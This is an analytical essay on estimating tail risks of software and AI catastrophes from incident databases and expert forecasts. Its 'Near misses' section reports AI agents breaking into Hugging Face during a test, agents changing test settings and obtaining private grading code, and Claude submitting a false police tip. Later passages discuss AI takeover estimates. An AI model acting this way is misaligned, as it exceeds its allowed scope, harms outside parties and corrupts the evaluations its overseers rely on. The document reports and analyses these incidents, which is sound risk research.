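Extrapolation also assumes that the future will resemble the period that produced the data. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published comment on Clauset and Woodard's paper, gives an example. A forecaster in 1864 who relied only on past data would have expected no American president to be assassinated in the next 40 years, but three were. The comment concedes that one example proves little, but the example shows how poorly a short record can predict rare human acts.

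The comment also cites evidence that terrorist attacks cluster because one attack temporarily raises the chance of others. System-wide cyber events may also cluster, and WannaCry and NotPetya, which exploited the same flaw, are a possible example. If they do, the events in 25 years of data provide less information than the same number of independent events would, and a quiet period is weaker evidence that the risk is low.

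The rate of 0.84 events a year is an average over two very different periods. In Johansmeyer's 2026 catalogue, 14 of the 24 events happened between 1998 and 2004, or two a year. The other ten happened over the next 21 years, or about one every two years. Using the recent rate would make every interval in the table about 1.8 times as long, but choosing a different curve would change the intervals much more.

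Changes in severity can matter much more, depending on the shape of the tail. Suppose society comes to depend so heavily on software that every failure costs twice as much. Trillion-dollar events then become 1.6 times as common under a power law with α = 0.64, and about three times as common under the lognormal in the table. With the cut-off at $200 billion, they become 19 times as common, because the cut-off moves to $400 billion. The curves that give catastrophe the lowest probability are therefore also the most sensitive to growing dependence on software.

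### Uncertainty about the tail index

An analyst who is unsure about α should calculate the probability of an extreme event for each plausible value and then average the probabilities. Taleb (2012), in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, explains why using the average α instead understates the risk. Lowering α raises the probability by more than raising α by the same amount lowers it.

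Suppose that α is equally likely to be 0.64, 0.90 or 1.15. The average α is about 0.90, which implies a trillion-dollar event about once in 710 years. Averaging the event rates implied by the three values instead gives once in 290 years, and the lowest α contributes 85% of that average rate. The 25 years without a loss above $100 billion are mild evidence against the lowest α. Updating on them with Bayes' rule lengthens the interval to about 450 years, still well below 710.

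The effect grows with the size of the loss. For a $100 trillion loss, averaging the rates across possible values of α gives a risk seven times as high as using the average α. Taleb proves that, far enough out, the tail follows the lowest possible α, however improbable that value is. The most extreme forecasts therefore depend on which values the analyst considers possible, and data can rarely rule out a value completely.

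Uncertainty about α also raises the average loss. For a power law with α above 1, the mean is α/(α − 1) times the minimum loss, or 4.3 times the minimum at α = 1.3. If α is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.5, the expected mean is seven times the minimum, although the average α is still 1.3. *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (Taleb, 2016) finds the same effect for the death tolls of wars, even though these have an upper limit. Unreliable historical records make α more uncertain, so they tend to raise the expected number of deaths.

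Taleb also claims that sample estimates of α are usually too high, which makes tails look too light. This does not hold for every method. In simulations by Eling and colleagues, the common estimators tended to make cyber tails look too heavy. An analyst can correct for a known bias in either direction, but the remaining uncertainty will still raise the average probability of an extreme event.

For cyber losses, that uncertainty is large. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* applied several estimators to 3,792 losses from Advisen and found that α varied greatly between them. It also varied with the number of extreme losses excluded. Excluding some is reasonable because the largest reported losses may be inaccurate or may never turn into payments, but they also contain most of the information about the tail. Depending on the method, the resulting insurance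 premiums ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was uninsurable.

The same averaging applies to the choice between curves. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in the cut-off at $200 billion and assigns the remaining 10% to the plain power law with α = 0.64. The combined estimate is then one trillion-dollar event about every 1,100 years, compared with one every 17,000 years under the cut-off alone. Even at 99% confidence in the cut-off, the combined estimate is one about every 6,800 years, and most of the risk still comes from the 1% chance that there is no cut-off.

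## The record of AI failures so far

Past AI failures are the most direct evidence of how severe AI failures can be. Several groups collect them, and the largest collections now hold thousands of cases. However, the collections consist mostly of news stories and rarely record losses in dollars or lives consistently.

### How a case enters a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, relies on volunteers to submit articles about harms. An editor then decides whether each article describes a new incident. The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and its editors do not rule on every factual claim. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions. Just 123 named contributors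 sent in 84% of those submissions.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated collection. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes articles in four-day windows, so it can count a story that returns to the news months later as a second incident.

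The third collection, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to sort the AIID's incidents by cause, type of harm and severity, but adds no new cases. The sorting is meant to make trends easier to see. Simon Mylius, one of the tracker's developers, told TIME that the AIID makes this hard by lumping together technologies as different as chatbots and self-driving cars. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. In a June 2026 extract of 1,498 incidents, 567 involved malicious actors, and only 314 fell under safety problems, failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves.

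The number of entries is a poor guide to the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the AIID, 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations, almost all of them from two entries that described general patterns. In the OECD's collection, only three individual cases remained from 77 entries for 2025 after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. How editors group harms also affects the tail, because merging a thousand small harms into one entry creates one large event.

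Many AI failures never reach a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and pass it on, and the database then has to find the report and accept it. Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers are the most likely to be included. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, adds that AI agents often fail silently, running normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

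*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) gives an idea of how strong this selection is. Of 72 reliability-related AIID incidents up to October 2021, 29 (40%) involved deaths or injuries. It is hard to believe that so large a share of all AI malfunctions hurt someone. Such selection makes the tail of the severity distribution look heavier than it is, as it does with dollar losses in the breach databases.

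### Ratings instead of losses

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposed adding a severity field to incident databases. Trout and colleagues propose that a shared industry database record estimated losses, among other details. For now, the main substitute is the MIT tracker, in which a language model rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm.

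These ratings are rough. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts each gave 100 severity ratings across ten incidents, working independently. Their agreement score was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other, though the experts' own agreement was low.

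*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) seems to be the closest anyone has come to a severity distribution. It analyses the extract of 1,498 incidents, of which 1,166 had a rating of 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 had a rating of 5. These ratings can't give a tail index, although they resemble a pattern of many small losses and a few large ones. They are only ranks, so the step from 4 to 5 could represent a tenfold or a thousandfold increase in losses. They also have a maximum, like the severity scores for software flaws.

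Giudici and colleagues measured how unevenly incidents were spread across the five ratings, rather than trying to fit a tail. They used extensions of the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality. Environmental harm scored highest on their main index, at 0.461. But the same formula gives 0.462 when every incident has the same rating, and nearly every incident had the same rating for environmental harm. According to an older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident had caused more than negligible direct environmental damage.

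A high value on this index can therefore mean that almost nothing serious has happened. Giudici and colleagues warn that the index does not measure absolute severity, but suggest it could help identify categories that need attention. Their other measure, from the earlier framework *AI Harmonics* (2025), increases as ratings move towards the top of the scale, and it ranks environmental harm last.

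In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve the label "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, and they class the AIID's cases as individual and local harms. By that standard, none of the ten incidents with the top financial rating was a catastrophe.

No published study appears to have fitted a tail index to AI incidents. Records of cyber incidents are an obvious substitute. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) matched 10,036 of 10,037 public cyber incidents to at least one type of loss in its model of AI agents, but it explicitly avoids using those records to estimate how often agents will cause insurance claims.

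### Incidents per unit of use

There is more evidence on frequency. Trout and colleagues built an index of AI incidents and an index of AI usage for 2023 to 2025 so that they could measure incidents relative to usage, as road deaths are measured per mile driven.

The incident index averages four series. One counts the AIID's incidents involving generative AI, and another counts lawsuits over such systems. The other two combine figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material. The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts twice. Trout and colleagues scaled each series to its 2023 level where they had data for that year.

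By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3. Incidents had grown by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by 80% in total. Dropping any one series gave a fall of between 69% and 89%. Trout and colleagues also tried dropping two series at a time, and incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of the 45 combinations.

These checks show that no single source drives the result, but they can't remove biases that several sources share. Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They have only three annual data points, and several series lack figures for 2023. The incident index mixes actual harms with ones that companies prevented and claims that no court has tested. Newer models also process much more text for each task, which inflates usage. Journalists may lose interest in routine failures, which would make AI look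 safer than it is, while better detection by companies would make it look more dangerous than it is.

The main index fell by 80%, or about 56% a year, but the only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the first to the second fell by about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may simply have become better at finding violations.

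Mengesha and colleagues' study of self-harm conversations avoids some of these problems because it compares one type of harm with the number of conversations in which it could occur. They estimate that Americans had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with a harmful or inadequate response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are uncertain because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. After allowing for errors in their inputs, they estimated a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, and a 32% chance that the trend was unclear.

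AI probably became safer per use, but the total number of incidents still grew. If the incident index is roughly right and the severity distribution stayed the same, incidents of every size became almost four times as common in two years. Trout and colleagues note that their ratio does not measure how losses are distributed.

### Are the worst losses growing?

Trout and colleagues also see "signs of thickening tails". Their first example is from 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company said had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also filed wrongful-death suits over chatbots, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

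A list like this cannot show that the tail is getting heavier because, as with cyberattacks, more incidents are enough to produce larger record losses. With an α of 0.9, a 3.8-fold increase in incidents would make the typical largest loss about 4.4 times as large. The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far bigger, but the refund is a famous case from 2022 and not necessarily the costliest. Trout and colleagues would need to compare the largest losses from different years.

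The 29 cases with deaths or injuries suggest that AI incidents had also killed people well before 2022. Many early cases involved other kinds of AI, so they do not refute a claim about language models. But they do show that a list running from a chatbot's refund policy to wrongful-death suits makes the trend look steeper than it would for AI as a whole. Most of the recent examples are also allegations, and courts may take years to decide what the losses were.

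A better test would set a fixed threshold, such as $1 million, and calculate each year what share of the losses above it exceeded $10 million. A rising share would mean a heavier tail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* found that incidents with moderate or severe harm of several types almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, but this is a count, not a share, and could have risen simply because there were more incidents overall.

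Trout and colleagues' stronger argument is that people are giving AI increasingly important work. An agent that can move money or delete a database can do more damage than a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. This is a good reason to expect larger losses, but we cannot infer the shape of their distribution from it.

### Who or what caused a death

A death enters the record of AI failures only if someone attributes it to AI. The AI Incident Database includes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, although MCAS, the flight-control software involved, did not learn from data. The MIT tracker rates that entry 4 out of 5 for physical harm. A forecaster who excludes it because MCAS was not AI removes one of the worst disasters in the database.

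AI's role in an air strike in Iran is disputed and harder to establish. The strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the war that began in February 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find targets, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

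Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

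Both accounts say the children died, but they differ on the cause. The AIID's definition requires only an alleged harm in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's definition requires the AI system to have led to the harm, directly or indirectly. If analysts with the same outdated intelligence would have chosen the same target without AI, the case for blaming AI is much weaker. Outsiders can't check this without the military's records.

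One decision of this kind can change an estimate of the tail. Suppose a database contains 20 fatal AI incidents and the Hill estimator, with a threshold of one death, gives an α of 2. Adding a single incident with 120 deaths lowers α to about 1.4. The estimated chance that a fatal incident kills more than 100 people then rises from 0.01% to about 0.15%. When a record has so few large death tolls, a dispute over the cause of one incident can change the estimate more than the choice of statistical method does.

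### Near misses

Two of the most serious disclosures of 2026 would add little to a record of deaths or financial losses. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another breach, in which five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed test settings and obtained private grading code.

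In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called that delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026) and The Business Times (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, October 2026).

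Both cases did some harm, but they matter more for the harm they could have done. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The break-in did cause harm, so by that strict definition it was an incident, but an analyst who studies catastrophes can still treat it as a near miss for a much larger event.

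Near misses are useful because they divide a rare event into two parts:

annual rate of catastrophes = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

If there are 20 near misses a year and one in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, a catastrophe will happen about once every 50 years. Forecasters would need centuries of data to estimate that rate from catastrophes alone, but they could estimate the rate of near misses within a few years.

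The second part, the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe, is much harder to estimate. After three years and 60 near misses without a catastrophe, that chance could still be as high as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 near misses a year, that would mean an average of one catastrophe a year. Investigators can narrow the range only by working out what stopped each event and how easily that safeguard could have failed. A spam label was enough to stop one false tip, but it might not stop thousands of more convincing ones.

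The existing databases are not well suited to counting near misses. In an early sample of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, 41 were classified as harm, 15 as near misses, and 44 as unclear. The OECD's hazard category includes general stories about what AI might do as well as events that almost caused harm. A rise in reported near misses may also mean only that companies have become better at detecting them.

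Pilots can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, and Trout and colleagues recommend a similar anonymous system for AI. But they doubt that developers will volunteer information that could damage their reputations, and want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. The EU already requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, and California requires a few leading developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the EU nor California requires the authorities to publish these reports, so outside researchers will still depend mainly on journalists and on what companies choose to disclose.

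## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and the tails they imply

No AI failure has killed a large share of humanity, so forecasters can't estimate the probability of one from past cases. They either use a rate from other kinds of disaster or ask well-informed people for their judgement. Either way, probabilities for two different death tolls are enough to imply a tail index, which we can compare with the tails of past software losses.

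### Rates from the history of mass death

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started with Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and compared each death toll with the world population at the time. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, so the chance of such an event is about 2% a year. Events that killed at least 10% were about ten times rarer, at 0.2% a year. The rate of events that kill at least a share r of humanity is therefore roughly proportional to 1/r, a power law with α = 1.

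All 11 were epidemics, wars or famines. Steinhardt also considered technological disasters but left them out because their death tolls were so much smaller.

The rate depends heavily on the starting date. Starting the count in the year 0 instead of 1500 would cut it from 2% a year to less than 1%, because Steinhardt's full list has 17 events that killed at least 1%, and at most six of them happened before 1500. Steinhardt thinks that missing records explain much of the apparent increase after 1500. But such events have been much rarer since about 1960, perhaps because famines have declined and the great powers have not fought each other directly.

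The 1/r rule also holds only over a limited range. It predicts that events killing 0.1% of humanity happen in 20% of years, but the recorded rate is 8%. Either historians have missed many smaller disasters or the true curve is closer to a lognormal. The rule also implies that an event kills everyone about once in 5,000 years. Our species has survived for roughly 200,000 years, in which the rule predicts about 40 extinctions, so the curve must bend downwards somewhere above 10%.

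The historical rate implies about a 5% chance that an event will kill 10% of humanity in the next 25 years. Steinhardt expected AI to add another 10 percentage points, a judgement that does not come from the data. AI can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate, as epidemics and human armies do in different ways. But Steinhardt also treats the fact that no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale as evidence that the risk from AI is lower.

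### Priors from many reference classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, estimates how likely superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to cause human extinction by 2070. To avoid depending on one kind of history, Freitas-Groff collected dozens of estimates, sorted them into reference classes and averaged them, giving more weight to the classes that seemed most relevant. The table gives the results for a 50-year period.

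| Reference class | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly capable species | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI incidents so far | 0–0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 0–59% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
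| All classes | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

The prior can be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes. The type of average alone changes it more than a hundredfold. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, while a geometric mean multiplies the estimates together, so a single tiny one can lower it greatly. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is 5%, and the geometric mean is 0.1%.

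Choices within each class matter just as much. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived, so the estimate is 50% if humans are the only relevant case. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven have not wiped out anything, so Freitas-Groff also divides by eight, which gives 6%. Dividing by the 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. These estimates use the same extinction data and differ only in how they define an intelligent species.

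The estimate from earlier inventions depends on how many are counted. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. To avoid a prior of zero, Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. After n threatening inventions that didn't cause extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will is 0.5/(n + 1). That gives 4.5% for ten inventions and 0.6% for 80. The count is the only input taken from the record, and it depends on a subjective judgment about which inventions seemed threatening.

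The class built on AI incidents is the closest to an extrapolation from past failures. Freitas-Groff took the frequency of "critical" incidents, used several distributions to estimate how often one would kill 8 billion people, and described the result as "tenuous and poor fit". At least one of the published figures must also be wrong, because the geometric mean is higher than the largest estimate it averages. Still, the arithmetic mean is about 1/90 of the one from animal extinctions, so forecasters who extrapolate from AI's failures so far will be much less worried than those who think of AI as a new species.

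*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects all such comparisons, including the one with animal extinctions. Freitas-Groff offers the priors only as a starting point that should be adjusted in light of other arguments. The exercise also produced a much higher figure for a different outcome. On average, the priors gave AI control of 16% to 26% of the resources that humans now control. A severity distribution measured in deaths would not capture a loss of control that killed no one.

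### Grilo and Dickens on the shape of the tail

Vasco Grilo and Michael Dickens, who both write about catastrophic risks, disagree about whether a power law can describe AI. Dickens had estimated, off the cuff, a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within that decade, then compared it with the history of war. Power laws fitted to battle deaths have an average α of 1.6, so a war has only a 2.5% chance of becoming ten times as deadly. If AI catastrophes followed the same power law, a 6% chance of killing everyone would imply a 239% chance of killing at least 10% of humanity, which is impossible.

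Strictly, Grilo should have worked with the expected number of events instead of a probability. If events occur at random and λ is the number expected over a period, the chance p of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), so

λ = −ln(1 − p)

A 6% chance of extinction corresponds to a λ of 0.062. With α = 1.6, that implies about 2.5 expected events within ten years that each kill at least 10% of humanity, and a 91% chance of at least one. This is possible but very implausible, so Grilo's point still holds after the correction. Anyone who gives extinction a 6% chance has to reject the assumption that AI catastrophes have a tail like that of wars.

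Dickens rejected a power law for AI deaths because he thought a superintelligent AI would most likely kill either everyone or no one. In his view, power laws suit mixtures of many different kinds of events, such as deaths from all disasters combined. He put the chance that AI kills about 10% of humanity within ten years at roughly 1 in 1,000. This could happen if, for example, a country gave an AI control of its nuclear weapons and the AI destroyed a number of cities, but he considered extinction much more likely.

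Grilo pointed out that the chance of losing at least 10% of humanity must include the chance of losing everyone. On Dickens's numbers, the chance of losing at least 10% is therefore about 6.1%, and an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% has a 98% chance of killing everyone. The equivalent α between 10% and 100% is less than 0.01, so the tail is almost flat over that range.

Grilo put the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next ten years below one in a million. He had also fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and extended it to a catastrophe that kills everyone. This gave a 0.004% chance of extinction by an AI malfunction before 2100.

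We can roughly reproduce the method with two Metaculus questions about malfunctions before 2032. At one point, users gave an 80% chance of a disaster with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a 25% chance of one with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Converting these probabilities to expected numbers of disasters and using the death thresholds gives an α of 0.75. If the same rate and slope continue, the chance of 8 billion deaths before 2100 is about 0.002%, close to Grilo's result. However, the dollar threshold rises 200-fold between the two questions while the death threshold rises only tenfold, so using dollars would give an α of 0.32.

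Dickens objected that 0.004% can't be a complete estimate even if the power law is probably right. Suppose Grilo is 99% confident in the power law and assigns the other 1% to a model in which extinction has a 30% chance. The combined estimate is then 0.3%, about 75 times higher. Dickens added that uncertainty about α would raise the estimated risk even within the power-law model.

Grilo replied that a power law is more likely to exaggerate the risk of extinction. Deaths cannot exceed the population, but a power law treats a toll of 8 billion as no less likely to double than a toll of 4 billion. In the records of wars and epidemics, frequency also falls faster at the highest death tolls. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, Grilo adds that a curve fitted to all wars falls too slowly among the deadliest ones, and guesses that fitting only the deadliest 1% or 10% would lower the estimated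 extinction risk by orders of magnitude. That method helps with wars, which have a long record, but it can't settle the dispute about AI, because Dickens objects that the deadliest case would have a different cause from the smaller ones.

Grilo's and Dickens's views lead to very different predictions about mid-sized disasters. If α is 0.75 and the chance of extinction by 2100 is 0.004%, we should expect about six AI disasters with at least 1,000 deaths this century and a 3% chance of one with at least a million. On Dickens's view, AI may cause ordinary accidents for years and then kill everyone, with little in between. If decades pass without an AI disaster that kills thousands, Grilo's estimate should fall even further, but Dickens's would hardly change until someone builds a superintelligent AI.

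Metaculus users do not seem to believe in a single power law either. In a separate series of questions, they gave a 33% chance that some disaster would kill at least 10% of humanity this century, a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one did, and a 50% chance that such an AI disaster would kill at least 95%. Together these answers imply a nearly 7% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 95% of humanity this century, more than 1,500 times Grilo's 0.004%. The estimate depends heavily on whether the extrapolation starts from small disasters or large ones. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) had earlier combined this series with Grilo's own guesses and others provided by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, and found that AI's importance relative to other risks was similar to what the philosopher Toby Ord had estimated.

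### Prediction markets

*The curve of AI death* agrees with Grilo on the shape of the tail. It argues that plagues, wars and financial crises all follow power laws, and that thought experiments about superintelligence are too weak to justify a nearly binary curve instead. It proposes testing this with markets for several death tolls on Manifold, a site where people bet play money.

Prediction markets on human extinction are nearly useless because people who bet on extinction could never collect their winnings. People who bet against it can win, but must tie up their money for years. At one point, two Manifold markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 stood at 13% and 5%.

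Markets on smaller disasters avoid this problem but need enough traders. One set of markets on AI disasters before 2029, each with fewer than 15 traders, gave a 55% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 56% chance of at least 10,000, although the second can't be more likely than the first. Prices like these can't be used to estimate the slope of the tail.

### The 2026 expert panel

The best recent forecasts come from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting short-term events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the panel and the general public conducted between 19 May and 10 June. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters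 and 35% among the public.

Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes, followed by military systems. A broad definition of "AI-driven" might already include the 737 MAX crashes or the air strike on the school in Minab, so part of the disagreement may be about which events to attribute to AI.

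Forecasters also answered a question about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
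|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. If they are right, the tail should fall steeply above the size of disaster that makes governments react.

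The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from all causes by 2100, with a median of 15% under rapid progress. That is about the same as the 14% or so implied by Steinhardt's historical rate, which makes no allowance for AI. Since the experts attributed 10% to AI, they appear to expect wars, epidemics and other disasters on this scale to be less than half as common as they have been since 1500. That may be reasonable after several calm decades.

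In the institute's first large tournament, in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and AI experts gave 12%. These figures are close to the 2026 experts' estimates for slow and rapid progress, respectively, so much of the disagreement in 2022 may have been about how powerful AI would become. The 2022 superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimated probability of extinction by AI when they assumed that AGI or something equally transformative would arrive by 2070.

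Medians can hide wide disagreement. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that 7 of 163 forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by AI at exactly zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later attempt to bring together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical of the risk. The worried group gave a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics gave 0.12%, and long discussions hardly changed either number.

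### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a second large study from 2026, reports much higher probabilities over a much shorter period. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody takes additional precautions.

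For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
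| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimates for the first two risks fell to 12%, but all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most systems of risk regulation would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable.

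The 18 risks overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The researchers warn that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe and that the outcomes are probably correlated. They also describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

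"Catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* defines it as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a political disaster such as the global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by the most severe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", and gave the full definition further down. The study does not show how much of the 21% involves any deaths.

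The forecasting panel also used a threshold of $100 billion, but paired it with 50 deaths instead of a million. Its answers imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031 of an event that passes either threshold, from any kind of AI. The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe from a single risk at 21.5% by 2030, even though their death threshold was 20,000 times higher. These answers are hard to reconcile. Some of the difference may come from political harms, which the panel's question did not include. Some may also come from the Delphi study's use of averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the panel reported medians.

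The Delphi scale also has a gap that makes it harder to estimate a tail. Its "severe" level stops at $10 billion and its "catastrophic" level starts at $100 billion. The costliest worms in Johansmeyer's catalogue caused losses between those amounts, so an expert who expected another event like them had to round the loss up or down.

### The tail implied by the panel

The panel's answers are better suited to estimating a tail because they concern two very different death tolls over the same period. The calculation treats the question about 50 deaths or $100 billion as if it were only about deaths. A 62% chance by 2050 corresponds to 0.97 expected events, since −ln(1 − 0.62) = 0.97. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, or about 820 million people, the 1% chance under slow progress corresponds to 0.010 expected events and the 5% chance under rapid progress to 0.051. The tail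 index is then

α = ln(0.97/λ) / ln(820,000,000/50)

where λ is the expected number of the larger catastrophes. This gives an α of about 0.27 for slow progress and 0.18 for rapid progress. With those values, an AI disaster of any size has a 53% or 67% chance of being at least ten times worse. For software losses with α = 0.90, the chance is 13%.

The next table shows how likely larger disasters would be by 2050 under different tails, all with the same 62% chance of at least 50 deaths. The last two rows use the tail indices of accidental and malicious financial losses in the Advisen database.

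| Tail | At least 1,000 deaths | At least 1 million | At least 820 million |
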